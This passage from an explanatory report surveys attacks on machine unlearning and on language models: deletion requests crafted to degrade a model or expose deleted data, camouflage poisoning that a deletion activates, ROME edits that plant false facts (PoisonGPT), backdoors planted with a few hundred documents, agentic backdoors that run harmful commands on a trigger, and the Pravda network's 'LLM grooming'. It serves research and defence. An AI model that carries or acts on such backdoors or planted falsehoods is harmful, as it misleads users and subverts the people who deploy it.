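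The damage can be much milder. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examined a model that had unlearned Harry Potter. On prompts about other people and things, the model made false statements or left answers incomplete more often than the original model did. However, the strongest difference had an AUC of only 0.644, where 0.5 would mean no detectable difference.

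According to *Confess What You Know* (2026), forget sets often include material that the model never learned well. Unlearning this material removes little, but it can still cause large updates to the weights that harm other knowledge. This is a problem for the insurer, which knows which letters it used for fine-tuning but not which of them the model memorised.

Image-and-text models have the same weakness. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) defines the resulting gaps as lost ability on harmless inputs whose internal representations lie next to those of the removed data. This agrees with Li and colleagues' explanation for text.

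### Restoring what the removal damaged

Li and colleagues propose a defence called Superposition-Aware Unlearning Protection (SAUP). The provider keeps a list of entities to protect. Before carrying out a request, it measures the overlap between the requested entities and those on the list. It then applies the usual unlearning method and trains the model on correct answers about the protected entities at risk.

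This extra training could also bring back the requested entities, because they share directions with the protected ones. SAUP therefore continues to unlearn the requested entities during recovery and pushes the overlapping representations apart. It also corrects the updates themselves. Let g_V be the gradient for restoring the protected entities and g_U the gradient for restoring the requested ones. SAUP replaces g_V with

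g_V − max(0, (g_V · g_U) ÷ ‖g_U‖²) g_U

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the subtraction leaves only the part of g_V at right angles to g_U. If they point in opposing directions, g_V stays as it is.

For general facts on Llama with gradient ascent, SAUP raised the targets from 0.498 to 0.800, close to their original 0.842. It also raised the proxies, which were supposed to stay removed, from 0.377 to 0.590. They had scored 0.830 before unlearning, so SAUP undid 47 per cent of the removal. Across the six combinations on Llama, the proxies rose by an average of 0.161. On Qwen, the change in the proxies ranged from a fall of 0.051 to a rise of 0.075, but unlearning had removed less from that model.

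The requested entities in the experiment stood for an attacker's proxies, but the provider cannot know that. In practice, a requested entity could be the name of someone with a genuine right to erasure, and SAUP would then restore part of what she had asked the provider to remove.

Ko and colleagues found the same conflict. When they retrained an unlearned model on the harmless questions it had got wrong, its answers improved, but between 10 and 90 per cent of its answers on the removed subjects became harmful again, depending on the training method. When they instead added those questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, the harmful answers did not return, but the model developed new gaps in its knowledge.

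A simpler defence would be to question the model after unlearning and repair whatever it gets wrong. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama with negative preference optimisation. Asking only for definitions missed between 24.6 and 35.2 per cent of the targets that the overlap measure had flagged, and using all three types of question missed between 4.9 and 18.4 per cent. Some of these may not be real misses, because the overlap measure predicts damage and the model may have retained its knowledge of those entities. The simpler repair was also worse at keeping removed knowledge out. For general facts, it left the targets at 0.797 and the proxies at 0.745, compared with 0.740 and 0.585 under SAUP.

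SAUP can protect only what is on the provider's list. In the experiments, the list covered every target because it contained every entity in the collection from which the targets came. A real provider might list countries, religions and common illnesses, but would probably leave out a medium-sized insurer and its products.

### Whether providers edit weights on request

The attack requires a provider that changes a model's weights when outsiders ask it to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not mention doing this in their public descriptions of how they handle requests about personal data. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how people can ask the company to stop personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, and its *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* describes removal "from model outputs". Anthropic says it has limited ability to find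 one person's information in its training data, and it considers complaints about Claude's responses individually. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says people can object to the processing of their data or ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses.

A provider could meet requests like these with an output filter, which leaves the weights unchanged, so the Proxy Unlearning Attack would not work. The three companies may also edit weights without announcing it, but no public evidence from them shows that the attack would currently work on their models.

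Identity checks are another obstacle. OpenAI asks for proof of identity, and requests normally come from the person concerned or an authorised representative. The simulated attacker could choose from as many as 100,000 people, places and things, but a real attacker could normally request the removal of only their own details. To assemble a useful set of proxies, a real attacker would need many accomplices or forged documents. *From Anchors to Supervision* proposes that people submit only a name, so that nobody can hide malicious text in a forget set. This would not stop the proxy attack, which needs only names.

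Providers have had good reasons not to edit weights. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) described fast unlearning methods as largely unexplored and not ready for use. According to *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025), the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark have argued that a language model's weights do not store personal data. If providers did start editing weights, they might have to handle many requests. Google receives an average of 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from its search results, and a provider that received even a fraction of that number could hardly check each one for hidden side effects.

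The insurer faces this problem more directly than its provider, because it controls its own adapter and its claimants can ask it to erase their files. The adapter is small enough to retrain from the original base model without the deleted files, so the insurer does not need approximate unlearning. Retraining completely removes the files' influence on the adapter without disturbing anything else. The insurer can collect requests and retrain regularly, as long as it meets the legal deadlines. It should also keep a fixed set of questions about its products, its brand and common medical terms, and ask them again whenever the provider updates the base model.

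## Deletion requests that degrade, delay or expose

An insurer that retrains its adapter without the deleted files avoids the side effects that the Proxy Unlearning Attack exploits. However, each retraining takes computation and leaves the model with less data to learn from. It also produces a second model that differs from the first because the files were deleted, and someone who has both can compare them.

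### Requesters who react or coordinate

Researchers usually test unlearning by deleting a random sample of the training data, but real requests depend on who makes them and why. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) studies two kinds of behaviour that could make requests more damaging. Adaptive requesters choose each deletion after seeing how the model changed following earlier ones. For example, a claimant might ask for deletion only after an update makes the assistant start repeating her details. Collective requesters act on knowledge of the whole training set. For instance, members of a guild of novelists might vote to withdraw all their books together.

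Cianfarani and Cohen ask how much error the most harmful requester could cause with a fixed number of deletions. They start with a simplified model whose training records are divided into groups, with the same yes-or-no label for every record in a group. The model gives the correct label for any group that has at least one record in the training data and guesses for the rest. If a group has 50 records, deleting 49 changes nothing, but deleting the last one makes the model wrong about that group half the time. If the group makes up a share p of future cases, the error rises by p ÷ 2.

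Choosing the deletions is then a knapsack problem, which means picking the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each group is an item, its number of records is the weight, and its share of future cases is the value. Suppose a model learned from 300 claims files and the requesters can delete 100. Subsidence accounts for 60 files and 20 per cent of future claims, burst pipes for 50 files and 18 per cent, and storm damage for 50 files and 17 per cent. Deleting the subsidence files leaves 40 deletions, too few to remove another whole group, so the error rises by 10 percentage points. Deleting the burst pipe and storm damage files instead raises it by 17.5 percentage points.

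People acting alone may know how common each type of claim is, but not how many files of each type the insurer holds, so they have to choose targets without knowing how many deletions each needs. Cianfarani and Cohen give an example with two equally common groups, where the requesters can delete half the expected number of records. Each group has about an even chance of being too large to delete. Someone who knows the counts can pick the smaller group and fails only if both are too large, so they succeed three times in four, while someone who guesses succeeds half the time. Coordination therefore increases the expected damage by a factor of 1.5 in this example.

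The proven advantage of reacting to updates is much smaller, at least 1.064 for people acting alone. If the provider retrains from scratch, the best collective requester gains nothing from seeing the updates, because a requester who knows all the data can plan every deletion request in advance.

Real images do not fall into such tidy groups, so for their experiments Cianfarani and Cohen ranked images by their Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes to a group's result. For record j in a dataset of n records, it is

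φ_j = (1/n) × the sum over S of [h(S ∪ {j}) − h(S)] ÷ (n−1 choose |S|)

where S runs over every subset of the other records and h(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on S. The value is the average gain in accuracy from adding the record to a smaller dataset. Computing it exactly for thousands of images is infeasible, so the researchers approximated it with a simpler classifier.

They trained an image classifier on 25,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. They then deleted 9,000 of the photographs in batches of 1,000 and retrained from scratch after each batch. The original accuracy was about 88 per cent.

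| Order of deletion | Accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
|---|---|
| Random | 83.2% |
| Highest Shapley value first, ranked once | 81.6% |
| Highest Shapley value first, ranked again after each batch | 62.7% |

Deleting images according to a single ranking by value did hardly more damage to the model than deleting them at random. Ranking the remaining images again after each batch did far more damage, perhaps because similar photographs can substitute for one another. Deleting one makes the next more valuable, which a fixed ranking misses. Someone with all the data could train models privately and work out much the same sequence beforehand, so the result depends more on knowing the data than on watching the provider's updates. When the values were estimated using separate photographs from the same source, the deletions did less damage than random ones.

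The damage also depended on the unlearning method. With SCRUB, an approximate method that trains a new model to imitate the old one except on the deleted data, accuracy fell slightly or not at all. The accuracy figures do not show whether SCRUB removed the photographs' influence as thoroughly as retraining did.

The experiment used one type of network and one dataset, and the requesters deleted 36 per cent of the data. An outsider is unlikely to know the insurer's claims files well enough to do this, or to control so many of them. The simplified model suggests a more realistic danger. If only 12 of the insurer's files concern subsidence in former mining areas, and one solicitor represents all 12 households, their requests could remove the subject from the adapter entirely.

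Those households may simply want their files erased. Coordinated deletion can also be a protest. Researchers use the term "data strike" for withdrawing data to put pressure on a company, and the novelists' guild might use one to demand payment. Cianfarani and Cohen add that coordinated requests could remove harmful behaviour from a model. Coordination is therefore not evidence of bad faith, and a provider that rejected requests because they arrived together would reject valid ones.

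### Small requests that do large damage

Approximate unlearning can fail after far fewer deletions. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025) tested a model that recognised handwritten digits with 99.0 per cent accuracy. They used its output scores to choose 25 training images to delete. Retraining without those images lowered accuracy only to 98.7 per cent. Influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted data, lowered it to 11.7 per cent, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

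That figure comes from a run close to the average of five, but results varied widely between runs. The choice of images mattered, since accuracy was still 90.2 per cent after influence unlearning was used to delete 25 images from a single class. Even without an attacker, Fisher unlearning, another approximate method, reduced accuracy to 10.1 per cent when the researchers deleted a random 5 per cent of the images.

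Jasiorski and colleagues propose a repair they call healing, in which the provider keeps some data out of training as a reserve. When it deletes a record, it takes the most similar record from the reserve and trains the model further on the remaining data and the replacement. After the 25 deletions, five rounds of this training raised accuracy from 78.2 to 98.9 per cent for Fisher unlearning, and from 11.7 to 87.7 per cent for influence unlearning. For influence unlearning, randomly chosen replacements gave higher accuracy, 92.7 per cent, so much of the recovery probably came from the extra training.

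Healing needs a lot of data: the researchers put 30 per cent of theirs in the reserve. It also restores some of what the model learned from the deleted record. For the insurer, each replacement would be another claimant's letter, and that claimant could ask for deletion too.

An attack can also distort a model's confidence in its answers without changing the answers themselves. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, chose deletions to do this and measured the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. In one test on CIFAR-10, these deletions raised the gap from 0.100 to 0.338, while random deletions left it at 0.100. A test that only counted correct answers would not detect the change. An insurer that pays small claims automatically when a model is at least 95 per cent confident could start paying the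 wrong ones.

A dishonest participant can also misuse deletion requests in federated learning, where several organisations train one model by exchanging updates to its weights and keep their own data private. In *FedMUA*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) consider a group of banks that share a credit-rating model. One bank wants the model to misjudge another bank's customer, so it asks the group to unlearn altered versions of its own records. The alterations make the model forget more about customers like the target than an honest request would. The attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time with only 0.3 per cent malicious requests. The malicious updates were much larger than ordinary ones in the early rounds, so the proposed defence shrinks unusually large updates.

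### The cost of retraining

Sharded retraining, known as SISA, reduces the computation needed for exact deletion. The provider divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. Each record influences only one model, so the provider retrains only that model when a record is deleted. With 20 equal shards, this takes a twentieth of the work of full retraining.

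An attacker can eliminate the computational saving from sharding by spreading deletion requests across the shards. In a system with 20 shards, a batch of 20 requests requires the provider to retrain a twentieth of the system if they all concern one shard, but all of it if there is one in each. Even without an attacker, 20 requests that fall at random affect an expected 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 12.8, shards, which is 64 per cent of the system. If the provider handles each request as it arrives, 20 requests take as much computation as a full retraining even if they all fall in the same shard.

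When Jasiorski and colleagues assumed that deletions affected all three of their shards, updating the models took nearly as long as retraining a single model. Before any deletions, the sharded models were less than 0.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, but their accuracy fell steadily as more data was deleted. The loss of accuracy is likely to be greater with 20 shards, because each model then learns from a twentieth of the data.

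Cianfarani and Cohen, citing earlier work, note that sharding also loses its guarantee of exact deletion against adaptive requesters. The guarantee relies on dividing the data into shards at random. A requester who has seen the models may be able to infer something about that division and use it to choose deletions, so the remaining data is no longer divided at random.

Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld gave an early demonstration in *Hard to Forget* (2022) that crafted training data can force compute-intensive retraining. They attacked a method that makes a quick correction after each deletion and requires the provider to retrain once the accumulated error reaches a limit. The attacker contributes records whose removal pushes the error towards that limit unusually fast, and then asks for their deletion.

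Newer methods reduce the computation needed for ordinary deletion requests. Thakur, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis*, reuse the calculation for one deleted record when they delete a similar one, and report an 82-fold speed-up over standard influence unlearning. An attacker could prevent this reuse by requesting the deletion of dissimilar records. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes an exact method that replays the recorded training process without the deleted records. In a test with nothing deleted, the replay exactly reproduced all 162 million numbers in a small language model. The provider must set up the recording before training, and deleting a record used early in training requires a longer replay than deleting one used late.

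The insurer's adapter is small, so a flood of requests would probably burden its staff more than its computers. The danger is greater for a provider that promises to delete data from a large model immediately. If the provider falls behind, valid requests wait, and the insurer may not receive updates it needs.

### Working out what was deleted

Publishing a result before and after a deletion can reveal the deleted record, even if neither result would do so alone. Suppose an insurer reports that five claims averaged £2,000, then deletes one and reports that the remaining four averaged £1,500. The totals are £10,000 and £6,000, so the deleted claim was for £4,000.

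A similar subtraction works on linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of a record's features. Let x be the deleted record's features, y its true value, β⁺ the weights before deletion, and β⁻ the weights after full retraining. If X is the table of all the original records' features, λ is the strength of the usual penalty on large weights, and C = XᵀX + λI, then

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = αx, where α = y − xᵀβ⁻

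The change in the weights, multiplied by C, is therefore the deleted record multiplied by α, the new model's error on that record. Most regressions include a constant feature that equals 1 in every record, so the product's entry for that feature is α itself. For example, if the product is (300, 13,500, 600) and the first entry belongs to the constant, α is 300, and dividing by it gives (1, 45, 2). The deleted record might describe a 45-year-old with two earlier claims. The new model underestimated her claim by £300, so the attacker can add £300 to the model's prediction for her to get the exact amount.

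Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed that the attacker doesn't need to know C exactly and can estimate it from public records of the same kind. They fully retrained the model after each deletion and recovered the deleted records almost perfectly from income models built on US census survey data. They also recovered recognisable images from simple image classifiers, with more error. Before any deletion, a strong membership inference attack on similar models trained on the survey data did little better than guessing, so the deletion created most of the exposure. The attacker needs the model's weights from both before and after the deletion, and the experiments deleted only one record at a time.

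Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, extended the comparison to language models. They fine-tuned models on a dataset, then started again from the pretrained model and fine-tuned on 90 per cent of the data. This is the procedure that the insurer would use for its adapter. The attacker knows the first half of a deleted text and can read both models' token probabilities. For each possible next token, the attacker computes

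log q = log p_after + w(log p_before − log p_after)

where w is greater than 1, so that the formula exaggerates the difference between the models. Suppose a token's probability was 0.3 before the deletion and 0.1 afterwards, while a rival token stayed at 0.4. With w = 2, the first token scores 0.1 × (0.3 ÷ 0.1)² = 0.9 and the rival scores 0.4. The old model alone would have chosen the rival.

The table gives the share of deleted texts whose second half the attacker recovered exactly. MUSE and TOFU are two standard benchmarks for unlearning.

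| Model and benchmark | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, MUSE | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, MUSE | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Phi-1.5, TOFU | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, TOFU | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

The low rates for the new model show that retraining worked as intended. Much of the risk comes from the old model, which an attacker could exploit even without a deletion request. Comparing the two models adds 4.0 to 12.3 percentage points.

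Approximate unlearning leaves a clearer trace. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that needs no part of the deleted text, only the weights before and after. The first layer of a language model stores a separate list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Unlearning a text changes the lists for the tokens involved, so the attacker can see which tokens to use. The attacker then builds sentences from them one token at a time and keeps those with the highest scores on

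(PPL_after − PPL_before) ÷ PPL_before^A

Here PPL is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability, and A is an exponent that grows with the length of the text. A high score means the old model assigned the text high probability and the new one does not.

The researchers tested the attack on Llama 2 7B, using TOFU and unlearning by gradient ascent. They recovered exact copies of 95.0 per cent of the deleted texts when the provider had deleted eight at a time, and 71.1 per cent when it had deleted 128. When they judged sentences only by the old model's perplexity, they recovered 28.8 per cent of the texts in batches of eight. In a separate test, compressing the new model's weights to four bits each made almost no difference.

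These models had memorised the texts well. In tests on a smaller model, exact recovery rose from 51.3 per cent after four passes over the training data to 83.8 per cent after six. When the attacker could read token probabilities but not weights, recovery after five passes fell from 76.3 to 55.0 per cent. An adapter that leaves the first layer unchanged would also keep the list of tokens from the attacker, but the 55.0 per cent recovery without weights suggests that this would only reduce the risk. Exact retraining was much more resistant, but the attack still recovered a small fraction of the texts.

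The insurer's customers see only text, so they cannot carry out either attack as tested, but an employee or contractor with access to archived versions could. Providers often keep old versions to audit or reverse a change. If the weights are public, anyone may have saved the earlier version, and the provider cannot recall it.

Deleting one person's data can also expose other people's. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that after researchers removed extractable email addresses from a model's training data and retrained the model, other people's addresses became extractable. These addresses had already been close to memorised in the original model. The researchers trained five more models and found that random variation did not explain the effect. An insurer that deletes one claimant's letter should therefore repeat its extraction tests on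 the remaining letters.

### A poison that deletion activates

A deletion can also complete an attack that began before training. The attacker contributes poisoned records and a second set, called camouflage, that cancels their effect, so the model behaves normally and passes its tests. The attacker then asks for the camouflage to be deleted, and the poison takes effect. Di and colleagues developed this attack, and it is described by both Chen and colleagues and Jasiorski and colleagues.

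A dishonest repair firm could try this on a model that the insurer uses to check invoices. Some of the firm's invoices would train the model to approve inflated prices for a particular part, while others would train it to flag them. If the firm then withdrew the second group, only the first would remain in the training data. Exact retraining gives no protection, because it produces the same model as training on the poisoned data without the camouflage.

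If a firm asks to delete an odd selection of its records, the insurer can leave all of that firm's records out of the next version, because the request does not oblige it to keep training on the rest. This removes the poisoned records along with the camouflage records, if both came from the same firm. An attacker who contributes through several firms would be harder to catch.

### Protecting the model while honouring requests

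Processing deletion requests in batches saves computation and makes the deleted records harder to separate. If the insurer in the averages example had deleted two claims together, the published figures would have revealed only their sum. Batching protects language models less, since the attack in *TRACE* still recovered most texts from batches of 128. Legal deadlines also limit batch size, so an insurer that receives three requests a month cannot wait for a hundred.

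A limit on requests per person stops one attacker from flooding the system and rarely affects anyone else. A limit on the total number of requests is harder to justify, because in a data strike each person may send a single valid request. The provider can queue requests, but it still has to answer them. Identity checks stop an attacker from posing as 500 claimants, but they do not stop 500 real claimants from acting together. Checks that are too strict also discourage people who have a right to deletion.

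The provider should also confirm that the record was in the training data. Jasiorski and colleagues describe attacks that request the "unlearning" of data the model was never trained on. A provider can block these by comparing hashes, short codes computed from each record, for the submitted data and the training data. Requiring an exact match is enough to catch altered records, such as those in the attack on the banks' credit model. But a claimant should not have to supply a perfect copy of her letter. The insurer can find it from her name and policy number and use its own copy for the deletion.

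Differential privacy, which Bertran and colleagues recommend, gives the strongest protection against comparisons of model versions before and after a deletion. If the insurer trains both versions from scratch with fresh noise, the pair reveals no more about the deleted letter than the first version's guarantee allows, because the second version never used it. The guarantee weakens for claimants who stay in the data, since each new version uses their letters again, with the same effect as repeated copies in the training data. Handling deletions in fewer, larger batches slows this loss. Adding more noise could offset it but would reduce accuracy.

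Adding noise during unlearning without such a guarantee works less well. In a test in *TRACE*, the attacker recovered an average of 87.5 per cent of each deleted text's words in their original order. The strongest noise reduced this to 40.6 per cent, but it also made the unlearning less thorough, so the new model gave the deleted texts a higher probability. Restricting access to old versions does not weaken the unlearning. The insurer should delete archived adapters when it no longer needs them, and encrypt any that it must keep for an audit.

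Before releasing a retrained adapter, the insurer should test the adapter's accuracy separately for each type of claim, because an average can hide lost accuracy on a rare type. If the model makes automatic decisions, the insurer should also check whether the model's stated confidence still matches its results. These tests can find lost accuracy but are unlikely to reveal a poison that affects only one part from one repair firm. If the new adapter fails on mining subsidence, the insurer still has to honour the deletion. It can send those questions to its staff until it has enough new files to train on.

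## False facts and hidden failures planted in a model

Most poisoning takes effect as soon as the model has learned from the planted data, unlike the repair firm's poison in the previous section, which needed a deletion request to activate it. An attacker may want the model to repeat a falsehood to everyone who asks about a subject, or to fail only when the input contains a trigger. An attacker who can alter the weights directly does not need to plant data.

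### False medical facts in training data

Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token of a text, whether or not the text is true. To test how an attacker could exploit this, Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) replaced a tiny share of the tokens in a popular training dataset with false medical information. According to a US health agency's summary of the study, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), even a small amount of false information could produce models that endanger patients. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, considers its use of only one training dataset a significant limitation.

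Standard tests are a poor defence against this attack. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026), a paper on the safe use of these models in hospitals, notes that poisoned models could still do well on common benchmarks. A benchmark score averages results across many subjects, so it can hide errors in the one subject an attacker may care about. Suppose the planted text concerns one vaccine, and two of a test's 1,000 questions mention it. If the model gets both wrong, its score falls by 0.2 percentage points. For a model that scores about 80 per cent, the sampling error on 1,000 questions is more than a full point, so the drop would be too small to notice.

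Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. A program breaks an answer into claims of this form, looks each one up, and flags any that the database doesn't contain. *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs*, a trade publication's account of the study, calls the approach promising because it verifies the answer independently of the model. The check works the same way whether the falsehood came from poisoned data or an honest mistake. But it will also flag true claims missing from the database, and it may miss dangerous advice that isn't a relationship between two concepts, such as telling a patient to wait a week before seeing a doctor.

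### Editing one fact in a downloadable model

Anyone who has a model's weights can change a fact in it without any training data. One layer of the model works roughly like a lookup table. It receives a list of numbers k that represents a subject, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, and passes on the result, which influences what the model writes about that subject. To plant a falsehood, the editor works out which output v* would lead to the false answer, and adds to W the matrix

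ΔW = (v* − Wk) kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

The edited layer then maps k to Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*. As in unlearning, the edit also changes the outputs for other subjects whose representations overlap with k, but here the attacker wants to keep those changes as small as possible.

The change is called a rank-one edit because it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. This means 8,192 numbers can specify a change to all 16.8 million entries of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. The published method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), also accounts for the inputs the layer usually receives, so that the edit changes the layer's outputs for them less.

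*PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023) used ROME to edit GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The edited model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, but gave normal answers to other questions. Huynh and Hardouin uploaded it to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, the page said that the uploader was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not reveal that it would spread a falsehood. Hugging Face later disabled the page.

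The edited and original models' scores differed by only 0.1 percentage points on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. This is weak evidence that tests in general would miss the edit, because ToxiGen has no questions about space travel. But a broad test of general knowledge would probably have missed it too, for the same reason as in the vaccine example. Huynh and Hardouin worked for Mithril Security, which was developing a tool to prove where models come from, so they had a commercial interest in showing the danger.

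A real attacker would have to keep the damage as narrow as in the Gagarin edit. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false medical facts into a model and found that the errors spread to related answers. This spread makes an edit more harmful, but also gives a tester more questions that could expose it.

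### A backdoor from 250 documents

An attacker who can only publish text on the web depends on a developer collecting enough of it to poison a model. Earlier research expressed the amount needed as a share of the training data, typically 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and half of them trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio commonly used to make efficient use of computation. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained a passage of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. The poisoned documents were meant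 to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. An increase of 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated. With 250 documents, models of every size ended training with an increase of more than 200, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

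The table compares 250 documents, which contain about 420,000 tokens, with the older assumption of 0.1 per cent. The last two columns are calculated from the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens.

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
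| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The share of poisoned documents fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about equally well. One likely reason is that the trigger never occurs in clean text. Each poisoned document strengthens the link between the trigger and gibberish, and extra clean data does little to weaken that link because it never shows the trigger followed by sensible text. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

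The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers tried other behaviours. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, further so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the same behaviour through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

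The number of poisoned examples needed varies between attacks. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to carry out a hidden action when a trigger appeared. Across 161 training runs, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, even when these made up almost half of the data. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoned models. The number needed can also depend on the size of each training step. In one test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Souly and colleagues found that increasing the step size reduced the number needed to pass 80 per cent success from 90 to 20. A developer therefore cannot treat 250, or any other figure from these experiments, as a safe limit.

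Publishing 250 web pages is easy, but the attacker also has to get them past the developer's filters and into the training data. Souly and colleagues did not test this step, because they inserted the poisoned documents into the data themselves. They cite an estimate that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a large public training dataset, and far more than 250 documents.

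The main experiment also used a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which requires no knowledge or reasoning and is easy to notice. The models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which also tend to train on many more tokens per weight. Souly and colleagues doubled the usual amount of data only for their two smallest model sizes. The attack still worked on those models, but their training was very different from that of a current commercial model.

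### Whether the backdoor survives later training

The 72 models had no chat training, which commercial models always receive before release. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive it, but they did test the German backdoor by training the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples reduced its success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and on Pythia it fell almost to zero. This test favoured the defender, who knew which behaviour to train against, though not the trigger.

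Other evidence on whether planted behaviours survive later training is mixed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, summarises a 2024 study in which 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data was poisoned. Three of the four planted behaviours measurably survived chat training: producing gibberish, repeating a planted belief and revealing the prompt. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, did not survive as well. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. This happened at all three model sizes tested.

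The most complete test so far is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 per cent poison, and then used only clean data to train them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command when its input contained the trigger. They ran each agent 32 times on every test task and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once.

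| Weights in the model | Trigger that occurs in ordinary work | Rare trigger that the attacker must insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates look high because each task allowed 32 attempts. If each attempt had an 8 per cent chance of success, 93 per cent of tasks (1 − 0.92³²) would count as successes. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Without a trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models performed about as well as the clean one on general benchmarks, averaging 58.5 per cent against 58.3 per cent.

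At 0.1 per cent, the poison was 100 million tokens, over 200 times as many as in the 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues tried much smaller amounts on the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate was still above zero at 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250-document experiment. A small dose can therefore leave some trace after clean training, but the result does not show that it would leave a reliable backdoor. The rise in success with model size is more worrying, although a trend across three small models is weak evidence about one a hundred times larger.

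### The Pravda network and chatbot answers

The best-known suspected case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the network's potential intent as "LLM grooming", a term its authors coined for publishing disinformation so that language models will pick it up.

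NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether ten leading chatbots would repeat false claims from a Moscow-based news network. They did so 33 per cent of the time, according to Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. The test covered 15 false stories (heise online, *Poisoning training data*). According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 33.5 per cent of answers repeated the falsehood, 48.2 per cent debunked it and 18.2 per cent were inconclusive.

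NewsGuard's report also says that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) attributes this figure to another organisation, the American Sunlight Project. The figure does not show how many of the articles any model learned from or retrieved.

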